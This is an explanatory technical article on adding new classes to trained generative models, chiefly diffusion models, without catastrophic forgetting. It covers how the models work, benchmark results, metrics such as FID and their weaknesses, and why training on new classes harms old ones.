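# Adding New Classes to a Trained Generative Model Without Forgetting the Old Ones

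## What does it mean to add a class to a trained generative model?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data resembling its training data, such as photographs, handwritten digits or music. A class-conditional generative model takes a class label, such as "dog" or "truck", and produces a sample of that class. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, can produce an image of any of the ten. Adding a class means training the network further so that it also produces a new class, such as bicycles, and still produces the original ten as before. Teaching it to produce bicycles is fairly easy, but preserving the original classes is hard, and most research on the subject concerns that problem.

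### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most recent work on the problem uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the form that much later work builds on. Training starts by spoiling a real image $x_0$ with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

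Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value, and $t$ is a step number between 1 and $T$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise. It is the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$ is a schedule of small noise variances. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and increased $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the weight on the original image falls to about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1000, where almost only noise remains.

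A network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, takes the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random steps, training images and noise, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared errors over all pixel values. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the target is all the noise in $x_t$, not just the noise added at the latest step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as supervised regression, because the training program added the noise itself and can compare the network's output against it. No network could recover the exact noise from a single noisy image. The best possible output is the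 average of all the noise patterns that could have led to that image, which depends on the clean images in the training data.

To generate an image, the sampling program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one operation, from $t = T$ down to $t = 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Each step subtracts a little of the estimated noise and then, except at the last step, adds a small amount of fresh noise $z$. The schedule sets the size of this noise, $\sigma_t$. The model uses the same weights for all thousand steps. The early, high-noise steps determine what the image shows, and the later, low-noise steps add detail. A faster sampler called DDIM can leave out the fresh noise and take far fewer steps, but its images are somewhat less sharp.

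Two other kinds of generative model appear in this literature. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that turns random noise into an image in a single pass and a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training sets the two against each other, so the generator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

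A flow-matching model learns which direction to move between noise and images, usually along the straight line $x = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,z$, where $x_0$ is an image, $z$ is noise, and $t$ now runs from 0 to 1. Sampling follows the learned directions from noise back to an image, and it needs fewer steps than diffusion because the paths are straighter. *Deep Generative Continual Learning using Functional LoRA* (Enescu and Sahbi, 2025) uses this kind of model for adding classes for that reason.

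### Where the label enters

A class-conditional diffusion model also takes a class label $c$ as input, so its output becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The label is an index into an embedding table, which holds one learned vector for each class.

In the diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, the network adds this class vector to another vector that encodes the step number. A small layer in each block turns the sum into numbers that scale and shift the block's internal signals. Earlier diffusion models use a convolutional network called a U-Net, and there Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wrote the operation as

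$$\mathrm{AdaGN}(h, y) = y_s\,\mathrm{GroupNorm}(h) + y_b$$

where $h$ is the output of an intermediate layer, GroupNorm brings it to a standard range, and the scale $y_s$ and shift $y_b$ come from a linear function of the step and class vectors. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the transformer version applies the same function to every patch of the image. So the row for "dog" holds no picture of a dog. It strengthens some features and weakens others in a network that every class uses.

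In Peebles and Xie's largest model, each class vector has 1,152 entries, so a new class adds 1,152 parameters that only it uses. All other parameters, including those in the layers that turn class vectors into scales and shifts, belong to the shared trunk, the part of the network that all classes use.

Most class-conditional diffusion models also rely on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program replaces the label, at random and with a fixed probability, by a "null" label $\varnothing$, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without knowledge of the class. Sampling then uses the combination

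$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

With $w = 0$ this is ordinary sampling. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the label makes, so the samples are clearer examples of the class but less varied. Peebles and Xie write the same formula with a scale $s = 1 + w$. Guided samples of every class depend on the model's prediction for the null label, which belongs to no class. Changing the training data to add a class changes that prediction, and so affects guided samples of all the classes.

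### The plainest way to add an eleventh class

Suppose a network has learned ten classes and its owner wants to add an eleventh. Naive fine-tuning adds a randomly initialised row to the embedding table and continues training with the same loss, using only images of the new class. The ten old rows receive no gradient because no training image carries their labels. With a freshly started optimiser, those rows don't change, but every training step also changes the trunk, which all the classes share.

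After enough training steps, the model generates images of the new class when given label eleven. Label three still selects the same row as before, but the weights that process this row have changed, so the model now produces an image of the new class or a blur.

In *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets*, Seff, Beatson and colleagues (2017) ran nearly this experiment on a small GAN. They trained it on the handwritten digits 1 and 2 from the MNIST collection, then added an input for the digit 3 and trained on 3s only. They held the random noise fixed, and during the first pass through the new data, one generated 1 gradually turned into what they call a "skinny 3".

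Diffusion models behave the same way. In *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models*, Zając, Deja and colleagues (2023) split ten classes into five pairs and trained a single model on the pairs in turn, for 20,000 steps each. At the end, the model produced only images resembling the last pair, even when the input specified an earlier class.

Wu, Herranz and colleagues (2018) measured this loss over a longer series of classes in *Memory Replay GANs*. They taught a GAN the ten digits one at a time, then used a separate classifier, trained on real digits, to check whether each generated image matched its label. The classifier found a match for 10.06% of the images, about what one would expect if all ten labels produced the same digit. A GAN that learned all ten digits together scored 96.92%.

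Joint training, which learns all classes together, is the usual upper baseline, and naive fine-tuning is the lower one. *CLoG* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this problem, measured both for diffusion models on seven datasets. The table gives each method's average FID over all classes at the end of training. FID is a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

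| Dataset | Additions × classes in each | Images per addition | Joint training | Naive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5 × 2 | 12,000 | 5.59 | 115.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 × 2 | 12,000 | 9.02 | 139.81 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 5 × 2 | 10,000 | 30.19 | 115.60 |
| Oxford-Flowers | 5 × 20 | about 1,400 | 48.81 | 102.98 |
| CUB-Birds | 10 × 20 | about 1,200 | 49.30 | 98.89 |
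| Stanford-Cars | 14 × 14 | about 600 | 27.97 | 42.81 |
| ImageNet-1k (objects) | 20 × 50 | about 64,000 | 47.27 | 91.46 |

Naive fine-tuning does worse than joint training in every case. The gap is smallest for cars, plausibly because cars look so alike that a network that has drifted towards new car models still produces something close to the old ones. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, since birds also resemble one another and their gap is much wider. Joint training does not always give the best result either. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues got a slightly better FID, 4.12, by training a separate model for each pair of digits.

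### Catastrophic forgetting

This failure is called catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on old classes caused by training on new data. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in a small network that learned addition. They trained the network on seventeen problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on seventeen problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Its performance dropped at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

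Their second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned one list of paired words and then a second list that gave the same cues new partners. After the same amount of training on the second list, people still got about half of the first list right, while the network got almost none of it right. The network tended to give the new partner when the old one was correct, much as a generator trained on a new class produces that class when given an old label. When McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists at once, it learned them easily, so it had enough capacity for both and the forgetting came from training on them in sequence. They tried more hidden units, other learning rates, longer practice on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these solved the problem.

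Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 for networks modelling recognition memory, again after as little as one round of new learning. The faulty outputs often blended old and new items.

Both papers relate to the stability–plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is a model's ability to learn the new classes well, and stability is its ability to keep the old ones. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but no plasticity, and naive fine-tuning does nearly the opposite. A useful method has to balance the two, which remains difficult. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta et al., 2025) still calls forgetting a central obstacle.

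### Variants of the problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a sequence of tasks, each a batch of new classes learned together. In Enescu and Sahbi's version, no class belongs to two tasks, and after each task the model must cover every class learned so far. Papers differ in what they allow within this setup, so results from one setting may not carry over to another.

Access to old data makes the largest practical difference. The strict version of the problem forbids keeping any. Zhang and colleagues let some methods store a small sample of old images, 200 for most of their datasets and 5,000 for ImageNet, whose full training set has more than a million.

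Most experiments supply a label at sampling, but it may be coarse. Zając and colleagues gave their model the task number, which identifies a pair of classes rather than a single class. Masip, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, gave no label, so their model had to keep producing old classes as well as new ones from noise alone. Working without labels is harder in at least one respect, because the same noise has to map to two different sets of images. For this reason, when Seff and colleagues tried to protect the weights of a GAN without labels, training on the new data overcame the protection however strong they made it.

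The number of additions also matters, because errors can build up from task to task. A method that works after one addition may fail after ten. Wu and colleagues added digits one at a time, for ten tasks in all, and the sequences in *CLoG* range from 5 to 20 tasks.

The amount of new data varies even more, from 64,000 images per task down to five. The five-image case belongs to a setting that the survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) calls concept-conditional. In this setting, a user starts with a large text-to-image model already trained on a vast collection and adds one particular thing, such as their own dog, which they then place in new scenes by writing a text prompt. In the label-conditioned setting, the model has been trained only on the classes introduced so far.

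### Why not retrain on everything?

Masip and colleagues observe that practitioners typically retrain on all the data seen so far whenever new data come in. For a ten-class model of small images, this is the sensible choice. Such joint training needs no special method, and its performance is the standard that special methods try to reach.

Retraining takes more compute as the model grows, though. Peebles and Xie trained their best ImageNet model for 7 million steps at roughly 5.7 steps a second, or about two weeks, on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Zając and colleagues cite some 650 million training images for OpenAI's text-to-image model DALL-E 2, and 56 days of training for open-source versions of it. Repeating that much training for each new class makes little sense if the network's weights already contain most of what it needs.

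Sometimes the old data are unavailable. Masip and colleagues point out that privacy rules may forbid keeping them. Seff and colleagues give the examples of a machine that learns from a continuous camera feed and cannot practically store all of it, and a model that can be trained on several private datasets in turn but cannot return to earlier ones. Anyone who has obtained only a model's trained weights also lacks the old data.

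The remedies fall into four families. Experience replay keeps some real examples of the old classes and mixes them into the training on the new ones. Generative replay instead mixes in images generated by a frozen copy of the old model, which avoids storing real data. Regularisation methods add a loss term that penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the old classes. Parameter-isolation methods give each new class or task its own weights and keep the old weights fixed.

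## How can you tell that a generator has forgotten?

Comparing these remedies requires a measure of how much a model has forgotten. Wu and colleagues' classifier check measures the share of generated images that match their label. But a classifier may still recognise a blurred 3, and a model that drew the same 3 every time would score 100%. Most papers therefore use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones.

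### How FID works

FID uses Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For every image, real or generated, the evaluation program records the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final classification layer. These numbers, called features, reflect an image's content better than raw pixels do. The program then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features, once for the real images ($r$) and once for the generated ones ($g$), and combines them:

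$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is large when the average features of the two sets are far apart. The second term compares how much the features vary and how they vary together, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A model that produces too few kinds of image therefore gets a worse score. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero.

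Small grey images need preparation first. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes a typical procedure for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The program copies the grey channel three times to imitate a colour image and enlarges the image from 32 to 299 pixels a side. It then compares 10,000 generated images with the 10,000 real test images.

### Pooled or separate?

A pooled FID compares generated images of all the classes learned so far with real images of those classes, and it can fail to detect forgetting. A model that drew trucks when asked for dogs, and dogs when asked for trucks, could still have a perfect pooled FID.

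In *Trajectory Replay*, Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a model on microscope images of human cells from three experiments in turn, and compared two ways of rehearsing old data using a frozen earlier model. At the end, the two methods' pooled FIDs differed modestly, at 17.2 and 22.2, but their FIDs on images from the oldest experiment alone were about 40 and 71.

Computing a separate FID for each task or class shows which ones have got worse, but it requires enough images of each. Palma and colleagues had only a few dozen test images for each of 1,071 genetic perturbations, too few for separate scores. Even Fashion-MNIST has only 1,000 test images per class, fewer than the number of features FID uses. Many papers compromise by computing one FID per task.

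### Average FID and FID forgetting

Let $F_{i,j}$ be the FID on task $i$ after the model has finished training on task $j$. For a sequence of $N$ tasks, the two standard measures are

$$\text{average FID} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{i,N}, \qquad \text{FID forgetting} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F_{i,N} - F_{i,i}\right)$$

Average FID describes the model at the end of the task sequence. FID forgetting measures how much each task's FID has worsened since the model learned that task. Zając and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) report both. The last task always contributes zero to forgetting, because the model has had no time to forget it. With five tasks, the average rise in FID over the four older ones is therefore a quarter larger than the published figure, which averages over all five.

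Subtracting forgetting from average FID leaves the average of $F_{i,i}$, the FID of each task just after the model learned it. This average measures plasticity, and papers rarely report it. The last column below shows it for two of the methods that Zając and colleagues tested. One is naive fine-tuning, and the other adds an L2 penalty that discourages every weight from moving away from its earlier value.

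| Dataset | Method | Average FID | FID forgetting | FID just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Naive fine-tuning | 61.97 | 55.59 | 6.38 |
| MNIST | L2 penalty | 46.02 | 13.11 | 32.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Naive fine-tuning | 107.53 | 94.57 | 12.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L2 penalty | 95.46 | −1.76 | 97.22 |

On MNIST, with naive fine-tuning, the model learned each pair of digits well and then forgot it. The L2 penalty cut forgetting by three quarters, but largely because the model never learned the later digits properly and so had less to forget. Its average of 32.91 overstates how well it learned those digits, because the average includes the first task, which the model learned before there were any earlier weights to stay close to.

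The L2 penalty's result on Fashion-MNIST is more extreme. Its forgetting score is the best in the comparison and slightly negative, meaning that old tasks improved a little on average. But its images were about as bad just after learning as those from naive fine-tuning were at the end. Low forgetting can therefore mean low plasticity, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without the average FID.

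The same subtraction is useful for stronger methods. On a 20-task ImageNet sequence at 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues trained one model to match a frozen earlier copy on replayed images. It ended with an average FID of 69.0 and forgetting of 46.2, so its tasks averaged 22.8 when first learned. Adding a penalty on changes to important weights reduced average FID to 48.5 and forgetting to 15.2, but the tasks then averaged 33.3 when first learned. The penalty seems to have reduced plasticity somewhat but still improved the overall result. The size of the reduction in plasticity is uncertain because the forgetting figure of 46.2 has a standard error of 12.9.

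### Averages along the way

Scores from the end of a sequence don't show what happened in the middle. Liu, Ji and Chen (2025), in *How can Diffusion Models Evolve into Continual Generators?*, therefore report two averages. Mean Fidelity (MF) is average FID under another name. Incremental Mean Fidelity (IMF) takes the average FID over all tasks learned so far, after each task, and then averages these values:

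$$\mathrm{IMF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_{i,k}\right)$$

Lower is better for both MF and IMF, despite the word "fidelity". If IMF is below MF, the model was better on average earlier in the sequence than at the end. In Liu and colleagues' five-task MNIST experiment, an L2 penalty gave an MF of 105.34 and an IMF of 67.66, so its first four stages averaged about 58. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, gave an MF of 119.29 and an IMF of 176.59. Its first four stages averaged about 191, so the model was worse during the sequence than at the end. Liu and colleagues report that diffusion models sometimes fail suddenly on certain tasks, and such a failure can go undetected if the model is scored only at the end.

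A bad IMF value, like a bad average FID, may come from forgetting or from poor learning. Comparing values across papers is also risky. With an L2 penalty on a five-task split of MNIST, the final value was 46.02 in Zając and colleagues' experiment and 105.34 in this one, which used a different network, training and evaluation.

### Counting classes and training a classifier

A model without labels can forget a class simply by no longer producing it. To measure this, Masip and colleagues generated 10,000 images, had a separately trained classifier label them, and compared the class frequencies with those in the real data. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD):

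$$\mathrm{KLD} = \sum_c \pi_{\text{data}}(c)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(c)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the real data and $\pi_{\text{gen}}(c)$ is its share among the generated images. The KLD is zero when the shares match, and it grows without limit as any class disappears from the generated images. Suppose ten classes should be equally common, but the two newest each make up 40% of the output and the eight old ones each make up 2.5%. The KLD is then about 0.83, using natural logarithms. On Fashion-MNIST, Masip and colleagues measured 4.82 after naive fine-tuning and 0.08 after joint training.

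KLD can detect forgetting that pooled FID misses. On CIFAR-10, a naively fine-tuned model had a pooled FID of 55.8, while one that also rehearsed ten stored images had 62.0, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. But the fine-tuned model's KLD was 1.14, compared with 0.48 for the model with rehearsal, so it had clearly lost more of the old classes.

KLD is a weak measure of image quality, because a poor image still counts if the classifier assigns it to the right class. It also suits only models that generate images without being given a class. Palma and colleagues omitted it for their class-conditional ImageNet model, where the labels supplied at sampling fix the class proportions. For such models, the natural counterpart is to check whether each image matches its label, as Wu and colleagues did.

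Masip and colleagues also tested whether the generated images were good enough to learn from. They trained a classifier on the same sequence of tasks, using real images of the current classes and generated images of the old ones. For comparison, a classifier trained on real Fashion-MNIST images of all ten classes reached 92% accuracy. One fine-tuned on each task in turn, with no images of the old classes, reached only 17%, less than the 20% it would get by recognising just two classes perfectly.

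This test and FID can give different results. On CIFAR-10, a generator that rehearsed 100 stored images and one that learned to match a frozen copy of itself both had an FID of 42.3, but classifiers trained on their output reached 12% accuracy for the first and 31% for the second. On Fashion-MNIST, the generator that rehearsed stored images had a worse FID but led to a better classifier, with 79% accuracy against 72%. The classifier can also forget, so its accuracy doesn't measure the generator alone.

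### The likelihood trap

Likelihood might seem more principled than any of these measures. Researchers usually report it as bits per dimension, where lower is better. This is roughly the number of bits per pixel value that the model would need to encode a real image without loss.

Zając and colleagues showed that likelihood can favor a model that has forgotten over one that still generates the old classes. Under naive fine-tuning on MNIST, bits per dimension worsened by only 0.10 on average, to 2.13, but the model no longer generated the old digits. When the model instead rehearsed stored images at full weight, bits per dimension worsened by 0.72, but it still generated plausible old digits.

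The explanation lies in how a diffusion model's likelihood adds up. It is mostly a sum over denoising steps. With the common choice $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, each step contributes its average squared error times a weight $k_t$:

$$L_t = k_t\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2, \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

The weight is larger at low-noise steps. With the noise schedule from the previous section, it is about 0.019 at step 50 and 0.007 at step 700. The low-noise steps dominate the total, and naive fine-tuning barely harms the model's performance on them. The model gets much worse at the high-noise steps, which determine whether it can produce an old class at all, but these steps contribute little to the total.

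To compute the likelihood, the program gives the model real images of the old class with noise added. At the low-noise steps, the input already shows a 1 or a shirt, and the model only has to remove the noise. Generation starts from pure noise, with no such help.

### What FID misses

A high FID can mean that a model's images are unrealistic, or that they are realistic but cover only part of a class, such as a single breed of dog. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score cannot show which has happened. It also shows that a set of images needs little variety to get a good score. In its tests, 10,000 random real ImageNet images, less than 1% of the training set, had an FID of 4.13 when scored as if a generator had made them, and 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. A generator that memorised those images could score just as well.

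FID has no term that penalises copying, which matters for methods that rehearse a few stored images. Zając and colleagues stored 200 images per task and found that, at full rehearsal weight, the model overfitted to them at the low-noise steps.

Precision and recall are older metrics meant to separate the two failures. Precision is the share of generated images that fall near some real image, and recall is the share of real images that fall near some generated one. Vashist and colleagues found that the cutoff for "near" is often too loose. When they corrupted 5,000 images with increasing noise, both scores stayed at 1.00 even as the damage became visible.

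FID is also harder to apply to small images. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), the features FID uses are specialised for telling ImageNet classes apart, and on data far from ImageNet many of the network's responses are coincidental. Enlarged handwritten digits are surely far from ImageNet. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that differences in resizing can shift FID by several points on identical images. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses features from a lower layer for its low-resolution images, but the resulting values are not comparable with standard FID.

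Sample size may be the most serious weakness here, because scoring each task separately leaves fewer images per score. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIND* that the estimated covariance matrix cannot have full rank with 2,048 images or fewer. Liu and colleagues generated 2,048 images per evaluation.

Larger samples reduce the bias in FID but don't remove it. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ samples. It cites a constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. FID forgetting is the difference between two FIDs, so some of the bias cancels if both use the same number of images. Not all of it cancels, because the bias also depends on the distribution of the model's output, which changes as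 the model forgets. Differences of a point or two in forgetting therefore deserve little weight.

### Proposed replacements

One remedy keeps FID and corrects its bias. An existing estimator, $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$, computes FID on two thirds of the samples, doubles it, and subtracts the FID of the remaining third, which cancels the $1/n$ term. Chen and colleagues extended this idea, and their version was about as accurate with 10,000 samples as $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ was with 50,000.

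Berthet and colleagues propose a different distance, MIND. It projects the features onto many random directions, sorts the real and generated values along each, and averages the squared differences between matching positions. It needs no covariance matrix, and it reliably separated real from generated images using 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. Needing fewer images would make it more practical to score each task separately. *APEX* (2026) also drops the assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution.

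Vashist and colleagues propose the Chamfer distance, which consists of two numbers. The first is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real image, and the second is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. A model that had kept only part of an old class should do well on the first and badly on the second. A model that copied real images would also do well on the first, since a copy is at distance zero from a real image.

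Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, focus on the choice of features. Real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, and several recent generators score lower even though people can still tell their images from real ones. Their alternative, FDr, divides a generator's distance by that of real validation images and averages the ratio over several feature networks. Most continual-learning results are far above the range where FID saturates, so checking against a second network is probably the more useful part for this field. Palma and colleagues checked their cell images with features from DINOv2, a newer vision network, and their two rehearsal methods ranked in the same order as with FID.

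## Why does training on a new class damage the old ones?

Naive fine-tuning changes weights that the old classes also use. Some of these changes are harmless, and a short calculation shows which are not.

### One training step

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ be the losses on the old and new classes, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ their gradients. A step of gradient descent on the new class moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A Taylor expansion gives the old loss after that step:

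$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\,g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

The matrix $H_{\text{old}}$ holds the second derivatives of the old loss and measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

To first order, the effect of a training step on the old classes depends on the dot product of the new-class and old-class loss gradients. A step on the new class also improves the old ones if the gradients point in similar directions, and makes them worse if the gradients point in opposite directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on the old classes.

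A model that has finished learning its old classes is near a minimum of the old loss, so $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero. The first-order term then nearly vanishes, leaving the curvature term. This term cannot be negative at a minimum, so the step raises the old loss unless it moves the weights only in directions where that loss is flat.

The first step does very little damage, because the damage scales with $\eta^2$, but later steps in the same direction do more. Once the weights have moved by $\delta$, the gradient of the old classes' loss is no longer zero but about $H_{\text{old}}\,\delta$, as *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* notes, so further steps in that direction do first-order harm. Ten equal steps in one direction do about a hundred times the damage of one.

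The expansion is accurate only near the old minimum, and naive fine-tuning usually moves the weights well beyond it, so the expansion explains how forgetting starts better than how severe it becomes. It also helps explain how the remedies work. Regularisation methods penalise movement in directions where the old loss curves sharply. Replay adds the gradient of the old loss to each update, which pushes the weights back as soon as that loss starts to rise.

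### A model with one shared weight

Even a model with one shared weight $w$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class can forget. Its output for class $c$ is $w + b_c$. The weight represents the shared trunk, and the offsets represent the rows in the embedding table. The old class has a target of 1, which the model meets with $w = 1$ and $b_{\text{old}} = 0$. The new class has a target of 3, and its offset starts at 0. The loss is half the squared error.

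At first the model outputs 1 for the new class, but the target is 3. The gradients for $w$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are identical because raising either one raises the output equally. If both learn at the same rate, each closes half the gap, and training ends with $w = 2$ and $b_{\text{new}} = 1$. The output for the new class is now correct, but the old class uses the same $w$ with its unchanged offset of 0, so its output has risen from 1 to 2.

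| Training | $w$ | $b_{\text{old}}$ | $b_{\text{new}}$ | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New class only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New class only, $w$ frozen | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both classes together | 5/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 3 |

The first steps follow the expansion. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $w$ by 0.2 and the old loss from 0 to 0.02, which exactly equals the curvature term. The second step raises $w$ by another 0.16 and more than triples the old loss, to about 0.065.

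With $w$ frozen, training can fit the new class only by changing the new offset, which rises to 2 and leaves the old class unharmed. Training on both classes also fits both. The old output first drifts up to about 1.38, and then the old class's error brings it back to 1.

The damage is worse in a real network because the shared weights far outnumber those of any one class. Suppose the output were the sum of 99 shared weights and one class-specific offset, all learning at the same rate. The shared weights would cover 1.98 of the gap of 2, and the old output would end at 2.98, almost exactly the new class's target. Similarly, in the experiments described earlier, old labels came to produce images of the newest classes.

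Freezing is a worse tradeoff in a real network than in the toy model, where the offset can reach any target. A class vector that steers a frozen trunk may be unable to produce a class that looks unlike the old ones.

The toy model doesn't fail for lack of capacity, since several settings of its three parameters fit both classes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves something similar for a generator without labels. The generator is a mixture of two bell curves, one for the old data and one for the new, with an adjustable share for each. Training on new data alone drives the old curve's share to zero, even though the mixture could represent both. The old curve's share falls whenever it exceeds the fraction of new samples that the model assigns to that curve. When the curves are far apart, that fraction is nearly zero, so the share keeps falling.

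### Similar and dissimilar data

Whether a model forgets more when the new data differ more from the old depends on how much spare capacity it has, as Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*. They analysed linear regression with $p$ weights, trained to convergence on one task and then on a second. The second task keeps the same targets but rotates the inputs at random within $m$ of the $p$ dimensions, so the fraction $r = m/p$ measures how different the tasks are.

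If the data of the first task occupy only a few of the $p$ dimensions, the worst-case expected forgetting, suitably scaled, approaches

$$r^2(1-r)^2$$

Forgetting is zero for identical tasks and for completely different ones, and it peaks at 0.0625 when $r = 1/2$. If the data fill all $p$ dimensions, the formula becomes $2r$, and forgetting increases steadily with the difference between the tasks.

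The reason is geometric. Learning a task identical to the old one requires no change to the weights. Unrelated tasks rely on directions that are almost perpendicular in a space of many dimensions, so learning one barely affects the other. Half-similar tasks interfere because they share some directions but require different changes along them. In a space with few dimensions, even unrelated tasks have to overlap.

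Goldfarb and colleagues then tested the prediction on digit classifiers, creating a second task by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each 28-by-28 image. A network with 400 hidden units forgot the most when the square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide, and less when the square covered the whole image. With 20 hidden units, this peak was less pronounced, and shuffling a medium-sized square caused about as much forgetting as shuffling the whole image.

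If the result carries over to generators, the riskiest new class is one that uses many of the same features as an old class but in a different way, as trucks and cars perhaps do. Applying the result to generators is a large extrapolation, since it comes from two-task regression and shuffled digits. In a diffusion model, the inputs at the high-noise steps also look much the same for every class, so even very different classes may overlap at those steps.

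### Width, scale and pretraining

A bigger network has more spare room, so using one might reduce forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) found that increasing width reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. Two of the explanations it considers match terms in the expansion above. In wide networks, the gradients of different tasks may be closer to perpendicular, and the weights may move less. In the extreme case of small weight movement, called the lazy regime, a very wide network learns while its weights stay near their starting point and its internal features hardly change.

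Later work has qualified this. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that width helps in the lazy regime if training stops early. But Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, found that each further increase in width helps less, which some earlier experiments missed because they stopped at 2,048 units. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that weights still change a lot at widths beyond those in practical use, so ordinary networks are probably too narrow to benefit. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), extra width helps only when it reduces how much the network changes its features. That reduction is a drawback when a new class needs new features.

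The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as their size increases, and suggested that larger models keep the internal representations of different inputs closer to perpendicular. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) supports the trend for language models. In its experiments, fine-tuning erased up to 80% of the progress smaller models had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more.

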